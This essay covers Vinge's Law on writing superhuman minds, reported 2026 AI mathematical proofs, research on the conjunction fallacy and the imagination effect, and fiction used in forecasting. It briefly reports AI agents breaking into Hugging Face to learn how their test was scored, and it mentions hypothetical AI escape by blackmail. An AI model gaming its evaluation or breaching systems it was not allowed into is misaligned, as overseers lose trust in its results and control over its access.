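Vinge distinguished two ways for a mind to exceed ours. A "weakly superhuman" mind is like a human one but runs faster. He imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. At that ratio, each week of the jailers' time gives the prisoner about 19,000 years to plan an escape. A "strongly superhuman" mind also thinks better, in ways that speed alone would not produce. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of experience. He thought many speculations about superintelligence were based only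 on the weakly superhuman kind.

Fiction conveys speed fairly well. In Iain M. Banks's *Surface Detail* (2010), an intelligent warship fights a battle too fast for its human passenger to follow, then shows her a slowed-down version. Banks had to invent only the battle and the delay. Niven's trick also conveys speed, since the author thinks slowly and leaves the thinking out of the story. The trick works much better for a single decision than for a whole life. An author can spend sixty days working out ten seconds of a character's very fast thought, but no author has 19,000 years to spend on the prisoner's week.

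Better thought is much harder to convey. Daniel Keyes managed it in *Flowers for Algernon* (a story in 1959 and a novel in 1966) by starting with a narrator who understands less than the reader. Charlie Gordon, who has an IQ of 68, writes progress reports before and after an operation that makes him a genius. Early on he believes that the co-workers who mock him are his friends, and the reader can see that they aren't. His spelling, grammar and insight then improve from one report to the next. For most of this progression Charlie is no smarter than an intelligent novelist, so Keyes could write each step exactly.

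When Charlie nears his peak intelligence in *Flowers for Algernon*, Keyes has to change his method. Charlie discovers that the specialists who operated on him can't read many of the languages he reads, so the reader judges his intelligence by how far he has surpassed other people. He also finds that the larger an artificial gain in intelligence, the faster it will fade. Keyes gives this conclusion in the story but leaves the mathematics in a separate paper that the reader never sees. Charlie then declines, and Keyes can again write what he knows. The story conveys very well what it would be like to have one's mind transformed, but gives much less idea of what a transformed mind would think.

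### Keeping the mind out of sight

Several authors have avoided this difficulty by showing a superhuman mind mainly through its effects on others. Chiang's "The Evolution of Human Science" (2000) is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that last received a submission of original research twenty-five years earlier. "Metahumans" now make all the discoveries and share them in a form that ordinary people can't absorb. Human scientists interpret translations of metahuman papers and take metahuman devices apart to see how they work. No metahuman speaks in the story, so Chiang never has to write a metahuman's thoughts.

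Stanisław Lem took more of a risk in *Golem XIV* (1973, later expanded), in which an American military computer loses interest in war and lectures to scientists about humanity and itself. The ideas in the lectures had to be Lem's own, but he was an erudite essayist and had many. The story also gives a plausible reason why readers see only the part of a superhuman mind that a brilliant human could have written. Golem tells its listeners that it is simplifying for them and that its human manner is a convenience. A second machine, Honest Annie, won't talk to people at all, and Golem eventually falls silent too. The human scholars who introduce and annotate the lectures can only guess why.

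Iain M. Banks made superintelligent AIs into characters. The Minds in his Culture novels run starships and artificial worlds, and much of *Excession* (1996) consists of the messages they send one another. They gossip, conspire, make jokes and feel guilty. This makes them very enjoyable to read about, but their wit is Banks's own. Their favourite pastime is exploring imaginary universes with mathematics beyond human understanding, which he describes only in general terms.

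Vinge's own solution was to change the laws of nature. In an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he described two ways around the opaque wall that had kept him from writing about interstellar empires. One is a disaster that sets technology back. The other, which he used in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, is a galaxy divided into zones that limit how well anything can think. GreaterWrong notes that the limit tightens towards the centre, even for AI. Near-godlike Powers exist only at the outer edge, and most of the action takes place further in, among people and aliens whom a human can write. Vinge called the zones a "very tunable restriction on progress". He needed them for the plot and never suggested that the real galaxy works this way.

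### Predicting the winner without the moves

A version of Vinge's Law also applies to real minds. Deep Blue's builders could not predict its exact moves. If they could have, they would have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves. Yet they could confidently predict that it would beat them. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. We cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do, but we may be able to predict that it will achieve its goals.

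In chess, the confidence can be calculated. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results, and predicts the stronger player's expected score from the difference between two ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If the gap is 400 points, the exponent is −1, and the expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
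|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Over 100 games, a player rated 400 points higher should therefore score about 91 points, for example with 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. A spectator who barely knows the rules can predict this from the ratings alone, without foreseeing any of the moves.

The chess analogy weakens outside games. Chess ratings come from earlier results against opponents of known strength, and a new kind of mind acting in the world has no such record. Chess also has an agreed goal. Predicting that an agent will get what it wants is of little use if we don't know what that is. Few people would have guessed that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored.

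Skill also counts for less in some situations than in others. No player, however intelligent, can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because correct play always leads to a draw. Chess leaves far more room for skill, and nobody knows how much room there is in a war, a market or an attempt to escape from a computer. In his argument about the jailers, Vinge was sure the prisoner would get out but didn't say how. His prediction seems reasonable if the cell has some weakness to find and the jailers keep passing messages in and out, but no formula gives the odds of escape.

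An author can write that the superintelligence wins without showing the thinking behind the victory. This works in a story told by bystanders but frustrates readers when the superintelligence is the hero.

### Proofs that defeated the experts

Vinge often went further than his law. He told Blaschke that the world after superhuman intelligence would be "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. Sullivan (2005) objected in a discussion-group post, *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, that although it may be very hard to predict what a greater mind will do, that doesn't make the result impossible to understand afterwards. Sullivan thought people might well be able to understand a posthuman world that they could never have created, though perhaps too slowly to keep up with it.

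Nobody could test this in 2005. In 2026 AI began to prove theorems that the best human experts had failed to prove, and mathematicians could try to understand the proofs. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the results included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in one ranking, and each solution took an average of three hours of computing.

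One of the manuscripts proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large sets of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns. The conjecture states that even when some solution satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1 per cent is NP-hard, so a fast general method almost certainly doesn't exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about the release in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), which Zvi quotes. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, and their nine-year-old son taunted her by saying that a robot had solved her problem.

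The AI's write-up was hard for people to read, but Moshkovitz spent several weeks studying it with help from GPT-6 Astra and colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. On 4 November she gave a public talk about it, which Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, recommends to readers who have three hours. She explained where earlier attempts had got stuck and how the AI's new construction, a way of encoding information, gets past the obstacle, but she ran out of time before one of the last parts of the argument. Moshkovitz, a leading expert, had failed to find this proof in about seventeen years of trying, but she could explain most of it to an audience four weeks after seeing it.

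Another case is a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. In November, a start-up using an internal Claude model announced a proof. Aaronson had not yet understood it but believed it, partly because a computer had checked it and partly because other experts had already followed it. Four of those experts had written an exposition that he called beautiful.

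People have also built on such work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof uses a familiar geometric idea in an unexpected way, with tools from a distant branch of number theory (OpenAI, *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*). Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Hardly any specialists in this kind of geometry know the number theory involved (Aaronson, 2026), which suggests that the model succeeded partly through breadth of knowledge. Its written reasoning also shows how it reached the answer.

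### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis at first seemed a much better example of unintelligible work. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before, and separately written kernels guard against bugs (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). The organisation that develops Lean confirmed the proof the next day.

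For a few days people knew that the hypothesis was true but had almost no idea why. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof did not answer it at all (collected in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Alpöge had written that a version of the proof in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, though he later said this was a joke.

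The proof soon became easier to study. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000, less than half a per cent of the original's length, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote an account of the ideas, still incomplete at 265 pages. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that he explained the basic argument in 15 steps.

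On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes. She constructs a weighted sum over prime numbers and samples it only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on). If the sampled total stays within a certain growth limit, the hypothesis is true, because any exception would push the sum above that limit. The hardest part is proving that the total stays within the limit. Holtz doesn't prove this, and for now it rests on the Lean proof.

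Alpöge's experience supports Sullivan's distinction. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote, in a passage Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had set the direction by combining two ideas from a simpler problem, and Claude then supplied steps he had not thought of. For example, Claude suggested that the length of a certain chain of constructions should be the square root of the length of the sum under study. Alpöge saw at once how good the suggestion was and expected it to astonish other mathematicians. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the proof to Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, but professionals later studied the move and learned from it.

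### Whether superhuman work must be unintelligible

These cases are consistent with Vinge's Law. A novelist in 2020 who wanted a character to prove the Unique Games Conjecture on the page would have had to prove it first. But the cases are evidence against the idea that people could not understand superhuman work. Finding a proof, checking it and understanding it are different tasks, and people were much better at understanding the proofs of these theorems than at finding them.

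Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, though. A proof has to break down into steps that follow from one another, so a person or a program can check it without being able to invent it. There is no guarantee that a superhuman military strategy or business plan could be checked this way. It might look foolish until it worked, and even then observers could disagree about whether the cause was skill or luck.

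The machines also learned their mathematics from people. Rubinstein's account of the Riemann proof combines elliptic curves and theta functions in a surprising way, but specialists have studied both since the nineteenth century. An AI that invented its own concepts from scratch might be much harder to follow. Much of the explaining has also depended on AI. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini, and Holtz wrote her note with help from ChatGPT. People may go on understanding superhuman work only as long as the machines can and do explain it, which is the position of Golem's audience.

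None of this tests a gap as wide as the one between dogs and people. Sullivan doubted that the comparison holds. Dogs don't understand one another in the sense we mean either, so they may fail to understand humans because they lack general reasoning, not because humans are too complex. Sullivan appealed to the result that a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Humans might likewise be able to follow any argument given enough time, but if reading an explanation took a thousand years, it would be useless to anyone who needed to act on it.

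The new proofs give novelists another way to write such characters: an author can now ask an AI for a proof that no human has found and give it to a fictional genius. Readers could have the proof checked. The law would still technically hold, because the machine would be the author of that passage.

### What the workarounds do to fictional AI

Each workaround shapes the fictional minds, and a forecaster who reads many stories could mistake the resulting patterns for evidence about real AI.

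Authors need motives they can follow, so their superhuman characters tend to want what people want. Leon in "Understand" seeks beauty and self-knowledge, Reynolds hopes to save the world, and Banks's Minds care about friendship and reputation. Lem's Golem, which wants neither power nor company, is a rare exception. Authors also need plans they can explain by the last chapter, which rules out any plan that takes a better mind than theirs to devise. And if human characters are to win, the machine needs a weakness that a human author can think of. Vinge, for example, gave the Blight an ancient enemy, hidden on a ship. Audiences who want a good story also favour these features, but these limits would lead even a writer who cared only about accuracy to use them.

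Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a real superintelligence would have a weakness people could exploit. Suppose also that 90 per cent of novels about superintelligence include such a weakness, and that they would do so whether or not real ones will have it. The forecaster reads one of these novels and updates:

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.3

Even a hundred more such novels wouldn't change the estimate, and neither would stories set in futures where superintelligence never appears. In notes added to his essay in 2003, Vinge wrote that science fiction writers have "a bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or keeping them out of the plot. A story about a galaxy full of human starship captains may therefore show only what its author wanted to write about.

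This problem is smallest in stories told by bystanders, because the author has to invent only the human side. "The Evolution of Human Science" contains no superhuman plan or weakness that could turn out to be unrealistic. It does imply that human experts will work as interpreters for greater minds once those minds take over research. Several leading mathematicians spent November 2026 doing that.

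## How stories distort judgments of what is likely

A forecaster who allows for authors' habits can still go wrong, because a story also changes how likely its events seem. Detail and a clear chain of causes make a future easier to believe, but each detail is one more thing that has to come true. An AI is at least as likely to escape from a laboratory by any means as to escape by blackmailing a night guard, though the more detailed version may seem more likely.

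### The conjunction fallacy

The probability that two things are both true can't exceed the probability of either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people recognise that adding a detail to a description can't make it more probable. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85 per cent chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy and attributed it to resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist, so the longer description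 fits her better even though it covers fewer women.

The error was hard to remove. When people were asked which statement they would bet $10 on, 56 per cent still chose the feminist bank teller. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent rated her the more probable. Physicians given medical problems did no better than undergraduates. Most thought a patient with a blood clot in the lung was less likely to have partial paralysis, a very untypical symptom, than to have both partial paralysis and shortness of breath, a typical one. Across five such problems, an average of 91 per cent of the physicians made this error.

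The experiment that most resembled fiction took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The table gives the average estimates (geometric means) for this problem and two similar ones. 245 students answered the last one.

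| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Added cause | Cause and outcome together |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

The forecasters rated the two-step story more than three times as likely as its last step. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one version.

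A more charitable explanation is that the question about Poland gave its readers a plausible cause that the other forecasters hadn't thought of. In that case, 0.47 per cent may have been the sensible estimate and 0.14 per cent too low, and no individual forecaster was necessarily inconsistent. This can't excuse the answers about Linda, because there the same people compared both statements. But it leaves open whether a story about the future misleads its readers or informs them.

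In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a preregistered study of 1,032 people, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) replicated the fallacy for Linda but not for a second character, James. They also found no support for the view that people merely misread the word "and". Tversky and Kahneman had warned that they designed their problems to provoke the error, so the high rates don't show how often people make it in ordinary life.

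### Ten likely steps

A novel about the future is a very long conjunction. Suppose that a plot has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. Every step sounds likely, but the chance of the whole plot is

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11 per cent. For the plot to have an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 93 per cent.

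| Number of steps | Each step 80% likely | Each step 90% likely | Each step 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 86% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 36% |

It is easy to misuse this calculation to dismiss a scenario one dislikes. Each step's probability must be conditional on the earlier steps. If ten events would all follow from a single breakthrough, each might have a 50 per cent chance on its own, and the chance of all ten could also be close to 50 per cent, but multiplying the ten figures would give about 0.1 per cent. The 11 per cent in the example is also the probability of one particular plot, and other plots might lead to the same ending.

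The other ways a story could reach its ending matter most when that ending is a failure. Tversky and Kahneman observed that scenarios favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan, over outcomes that can happen in many individually unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. If a laboratory depends on ten safeguards, and each has a 95 per cent chance of holding given that the others do, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will fail. A novelist has to choose one of the possible failures, and readers may find that one far-fetched.

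### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without extra detail. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but didn't change their predictions of the team's record. Asking students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it made no further difference.

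Repetition can strengthen the effect. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students list people, places and objects they knew, then combined these at random. For each combination, the students imagined pleasant, unpleasant or neutral scenes that might happen to them within five years. On the last day, they imagined half the scenes once and half four times, then rated each scene's plausibility from 1 to 5.

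| Kind of scene | Imagined once | Imagined four times |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The rise for neutral scenes was small enough to be due to chance. Emotional scenes seemed less plausible than neutral ones at first, but about as plausible after repetition. A later experiment, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, also found that people rated scenes as more plausible when they had imagined them more often (2.93 against 2.60).

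These results may apply to fiction about AI, since novels and films consist mostly of emotional scenes and people repeatedly encounter the same few AI plots. But the students imagined events in their own lives, and they rated how plausible the events were, not how probable. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) report that people believe an imagined event will happen partly to the extent that it fits what they know about themselves. Nobody has comparable personal knowledge of life with a superintelligence. That might make a film's version easier to accept, because little in memory contradicts it, or harder, because nothing in memory supports it.

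Why imagining has this effect is also unsettled. Carroll attributed it to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or probable something is by how easily it comes to mind. A classic test of that habit has held up well in replication. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that about 2,900 people again judged certain letters to be more common at the start of words than in third place. The evidence is much weaker for a related claim, that people rely on how easy remembering feels. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that journals' tendency to publish only positive results could account for all 200 significant findings in its favour. In Szpunar and Schacter's data, the rise in plausibility was linked most closely to a rise in emotional arousal, and less closely to ease or detail.

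Experiments with planning scenarios have had more mixed results. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments in which using several scenarios made field experts neither more nor less confident overall. Their opinion of an investment depended on how it fared in the scenario they were considering, which gives whoever writes the scenario considerable influence over their judgment. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal gave people past sales figures and asked them to decide how much of a product to make. Those who also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario made worse decisions, so presenting two opposite stories doesn't reliably cancel the influence of each.

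### Generalizing from fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky noticed in the 2000s that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argues that such comparisons do harm even when nobody believes the stories.

Stories distort judgments of likelihood partly because they can't express uncertainty. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. A real author must choose one weapon, and readers then remember all the author's choices as a single package with a short name, such as "the *Matrix* scenario".

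Starting from that package also skips most of the work of forecasting. Yudkowsky measures this work in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Narrowing 2¹⁰⁰ possible futures down to four takes 98 bits, and picking out one of those four takes only two more. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put people in capsules treats one possibility among a vast number as one of two. Even someone who answers "no" has spent the discussion on robot armies and who would win, and may never ask what other kinds of mind an AI could have.

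People also treat stories as precedents. When asked to suppose that someone builds a very intelligent AI, they object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the film recorded a real event. After seeing a few of *Star Trek*'s Borg, who are part machine and pitiless, they expect anyone with a computer in their brain to be cold. Yudkowsky once made this mistake himself when someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that such implants add little intelligence. He protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing from a fictional character's injuries. The character's fate is some evidence of what Vinge thought, but it isn't evidence about real implants.

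Yudkowsky's examples come from conversations, and he doesn't measure how much the films changed anyone's estimates. The imagination experiments make his account more credible but don't test it directly.

### The good-story bias

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how fiction biases judgments about the future. Much of what people hear about the future is fiction, and familiar scenarios feel realistic. Because writers and studios choose scenarios that entertain, audiences will overestimate how likely those scenarios are. Films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it, because that wouldn't be much fun to watch. Bostrom thinks such an extinction may be much more probable than a successful defence against robot warriors.

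Bostrom suggests correcting for this bias by giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. This needn't make the future look safer, since some boring possibilities are disasters. He presents the bias as a reasonable suspicion and admits that the evidence on how people misjudge risks is ambiguous. He gives no way to work out how large the correction should be.

*Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* illustrates the bias with *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a pandemic whose makers consulted a scientist known for helping to eradicate smallpox. The film's virus kills 25 to 30 per cent of the people it infects, within 48 hours. The virus that caused the Covid-19 pandemic nine years later killed at most 1 per cent of infected people under 70, and usually took at least two weeks to do so. The essay recommends more scepticism about a prediction if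 it would make a good film, if it would mean that we live in interesting times, and if it is supposed to come true within three or four decades.

That test would have counted against some correct predictions. For example, a 1930 forecast of atomic bombs within twenty years would have met all three conditions. *Contagion* exaggerated the death rate but was right that a global pandemic could happen. If a prediction would make a good plot, that is a reason to ask whether people are repeating it because it is exciting, but the answer doesn't show whether the prediction is true.

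### Dismissing an idea as science fiction

Too much of this scepticism leads to the opposite error of rejecting an idea because it has appeared in stories. H. G. Wells complained in "The Extinction of Man" (1897) that if a writer put the sober probability of human extinction into a tale, every reviewer in London would call the theme impossible.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the error in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, published online to accompany their book on the dangers of superintelligence. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt urging work on an atomic bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Roosevelt dismissing the letter as science fiction because he had already come across the idea in Wells's *The World Set Free*. In fact, Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium. They conclude that science fiction writers are neither prophets nor "anti-prophets",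 and that it is nearly always better to ignore the fiction and examine the technology itself.

Wells wrote about an atomic bomb but also about a time machine, so an idea's appearing in his novels is weak evidence that it is possible. At most it is a sign of what scientists took seriously at the time, and a forecaster can learn that better from the scientists.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a stake in this, since "science fiction" is a common objection to their own warnings. But under their rule, a killer robot in a film is no reason either to dismiss the danger from AI or to believe in it.

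### Films and opinion about AI

If films distort judgment as much as Yudkowsky fears, they should also change what the public wants done about AI. In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting fears that come from films.

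Young and Carpenter report in Good Authority that they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that they would have fictional killer robots in mind, and half answered afterwards. Neither the order of the questions nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted viewers were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words.

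Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans dislike these weapons for reasons of their own. But the experiment tested the effect of reminding people of films about robots, which they had been watching all their lives. If those films had already shaped everyone's opinion, a reminder might add nothing. The result for devoted viewers is weaker evidence than the overall result, because people who are already uneasy about machines may choose to watch films about machines going wrong. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so its results may not apply well to people who now use AI every day.

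Arguments seem to move opinion more easily than labels. Carpenter found in an earlier survey that the phrase "killer robots" made no difference. But Michael Horowitz reports in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that support for autonomous weapons rises when people read that the weapons are more necessary.

Showing people a whole film is a stronger test than mentioning one. Markus Appel and colleagues showed participants either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of what such robots are. People with a clearer understanding also tended to feel more connected to the robots, which predicted a more favourable response. A film about robots can make them less alarming, so a forecaster can't assume that science fiction always pushes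 opinion towards fear.

Surveys since 2018 have continued to find that people who watch more science fiction hold different views of AI and gene editing from people who watch less. Like earlier surveys, they can't show whether the viewing or the opinions came first. They also mostly measure whether people support a technology. *Learning From Fiction* (2009), a review of psychological research, argues that fiction also affects which developments people consider most likely. Forecasters need to test that claim, which requires asking people for probabilities before and after they watch a film.

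### Possibilities nobody had considered

The best defence of stories is that they can suggest possibilities forecasters have missed. If the forecasters in Istanbul who judged the suspension of relations alone had never thought of Poland, they had in effect given that route a probability of zero. The usual rule for updating beliefs multiplies the earlier probability by the strength of the evidence, so no later evidence could have raised it above zero. They first had to think of the possibility, and a two-line story was enough to suggest it.

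Tversky and Kahneman, despite their warnings, accept this use, writing that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. Anyone who puts the invasion and suspension together at 0.47 per cent must put suspension, by whatever route, at least that high. Similarly, a forecaster might have thought of three ways for an AI project to end in disaster, with a combined probability of 2 per cent. If a novel suggests a fourth, and the forecaster judges from evidence outside the novel that it has a 1 per cent chance of happening without any of the first three, the total should rise to 3 per cent.

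A story can also make a known possibility easier to act on. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* argues that people can understand a numerical projection and still struggle to imagine what it describes, whereas a causal sequence is easier to follow. Szilard's reading of Wells may have had this effect. He said it was why he understood what a chain reaction would mean, though it didn't help him find one.

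Yudkowsky would reply that remembered fiction mostly stops people from imagining anything else. That may happen to a planner who starts with a novel, but one who reads it after listing several dangers may find another to add.

Estimating frequencies can also reduce the false confidence that a story creates, without discarding the story's idea. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65 per cent of the students gave a higher one. The share who made this error fell to 25 per cent when the question was how many men out of 100, and to 11 per cent when students also estimated how many were over 55. Chandrashekar and colleagues found that estimating frequencies doesn't eliminate the error about Linda. A reader of a novel about an AI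 disaster could still imagine 100 futures and estimate first in how many the disaster happens at all, then in how many it happens the way the novel describes.

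## Stories written to forecast

Novelists and screenwriters mostly want to hold an audience, and a forecaster has to allow for that. But companies, armies and AI researchers have produced stories to think about the future. Some wanted only useful ideas, while others put dates and numbers into the plot so that readers could check them later.

### Fiction on commission

A chip designer has to guess what people will do with a computer years before it goes on sale. Brian David Johnson, then the futurist at the chip maker Intel, used short stories for this and described the method in *Science Fiction Prototyping* (2011). The writer chooses a technology that scientists are already working on and builds a world around it. The plot introduces the technology, follows its effects on people and shows how they adapt. The writer and the engineers then discuss what they have learned. Intel also ran the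 Tomorrow Project, which published stories by established novelists. No published study compares these stories with Intel's later products, so outsiders can't tell whether the method improved any of those products.

France's defence ministry launched its Red Team Défense in 2020. About ten science fiction writers, scriptwriters and illustrators invented threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060. Scientists advised them on plausibility, and officers considered how the armed forces could respond. In one published scenario, people uprooted by climate change form a pirate nation at sea. In another, citizens withdraw into digital bubbles and no longer share a common view of reality. The ministry kept some scenarios secret, so outsiders cannot check the accuracy of the full set, and the published ones cannot be checked until at least 2030. There is no public evidence that any of the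 published scenarios changed a purchase or a plan.

In 2023, the British Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, Dstl, published *Stories from Tomorrow*, which contains eight short stories by the American writers P. W. Singer and August Cole, who call their work "useful fiction". They imagined people using technologies that the laboratory was studying, partly to reach readers who would not finish a technical report. This aim would be easy to test. One group of officials could read the stories while another read a plain summary of the same research, and judges could compare the plans the two groups wrote without knowing which group wrote each plan. Dstl has published no such test. The nearest evidence comes from Phadnis and colleagues, who found that planning scenarios can sway experts' opinions of an investment.

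One can at least trace fiction's influence in the text of a policy. Yadav (2024), in *Science Fiction as the Blueprint*, argues that governments should use science fiction when deciding how to regulate new technology, and cites the European Parliament's 2017 rules on robotics. The discussions opened with references to *Frankenstein*, Čapek and Asimov, and the Parliament recommended treating Asimov's Three Laws as directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots. It also asked the European Commission to work towards legal status for robots. Yadav thinks the Parliament confused robots with AI. If so, the example counts against Yadav's proposal, because the stories led legislators to prepare for humanlike machines five years before chatbots came into wide use.

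### Searching novels for signs of war

Project Cassandra, named after the Trojan prophetess whom nobody believed, used existing novels. Jürgen Wertheimer, a professor of comparative literature, led the project at the University of Tübingen from 2017 with money from the German defence ministry.

The team paid more attention to how a country treated its books than to plots about future wars. They recorded which books won prizes, which caused scandals and which the authorities censored, and used these records to rate the risk of conflict. They reasoned that hostility towards a neighbour or a minority may become respectable in literature before it becomes government policy. The researchers first applied the method to past conflicts, including the war in Kosovo, and then to current ones. Supporters credit them with warning of unrest in Algeria before the protests that removed its president in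 2019, and of danger between Azerbaijan and Armenia before their 2020 war.

Two successes mean little without the number of warnings. Suppose that the team had put one country in five on its list at random, and that serious conflict then broke out in five countries. The chance that at least two of the five would be on the list is

1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. Azerbaijan and Armenia had also fought before, most recently in 2016, so an analyst who had read no novels could have named them. To show that literature adds something, the team would have needed to publish ratings for every country in advance and compare them with a simple rule, such as expecting war where there has recently been one. They published no such comparison, and there is no public evidence that a warning from the project changed a German decision.

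### *What 2026 looks like*

Since 2021 AI researchers have written stories that are much easier to check. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described the next five years of AI in a few thousand words. Daniel Kokotajlo then worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and later joined OpenAI. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He pointed out that most authors work backwards from an ending they already have in mind, often to make a point, whereas real events unfold forwards and without that purpose.

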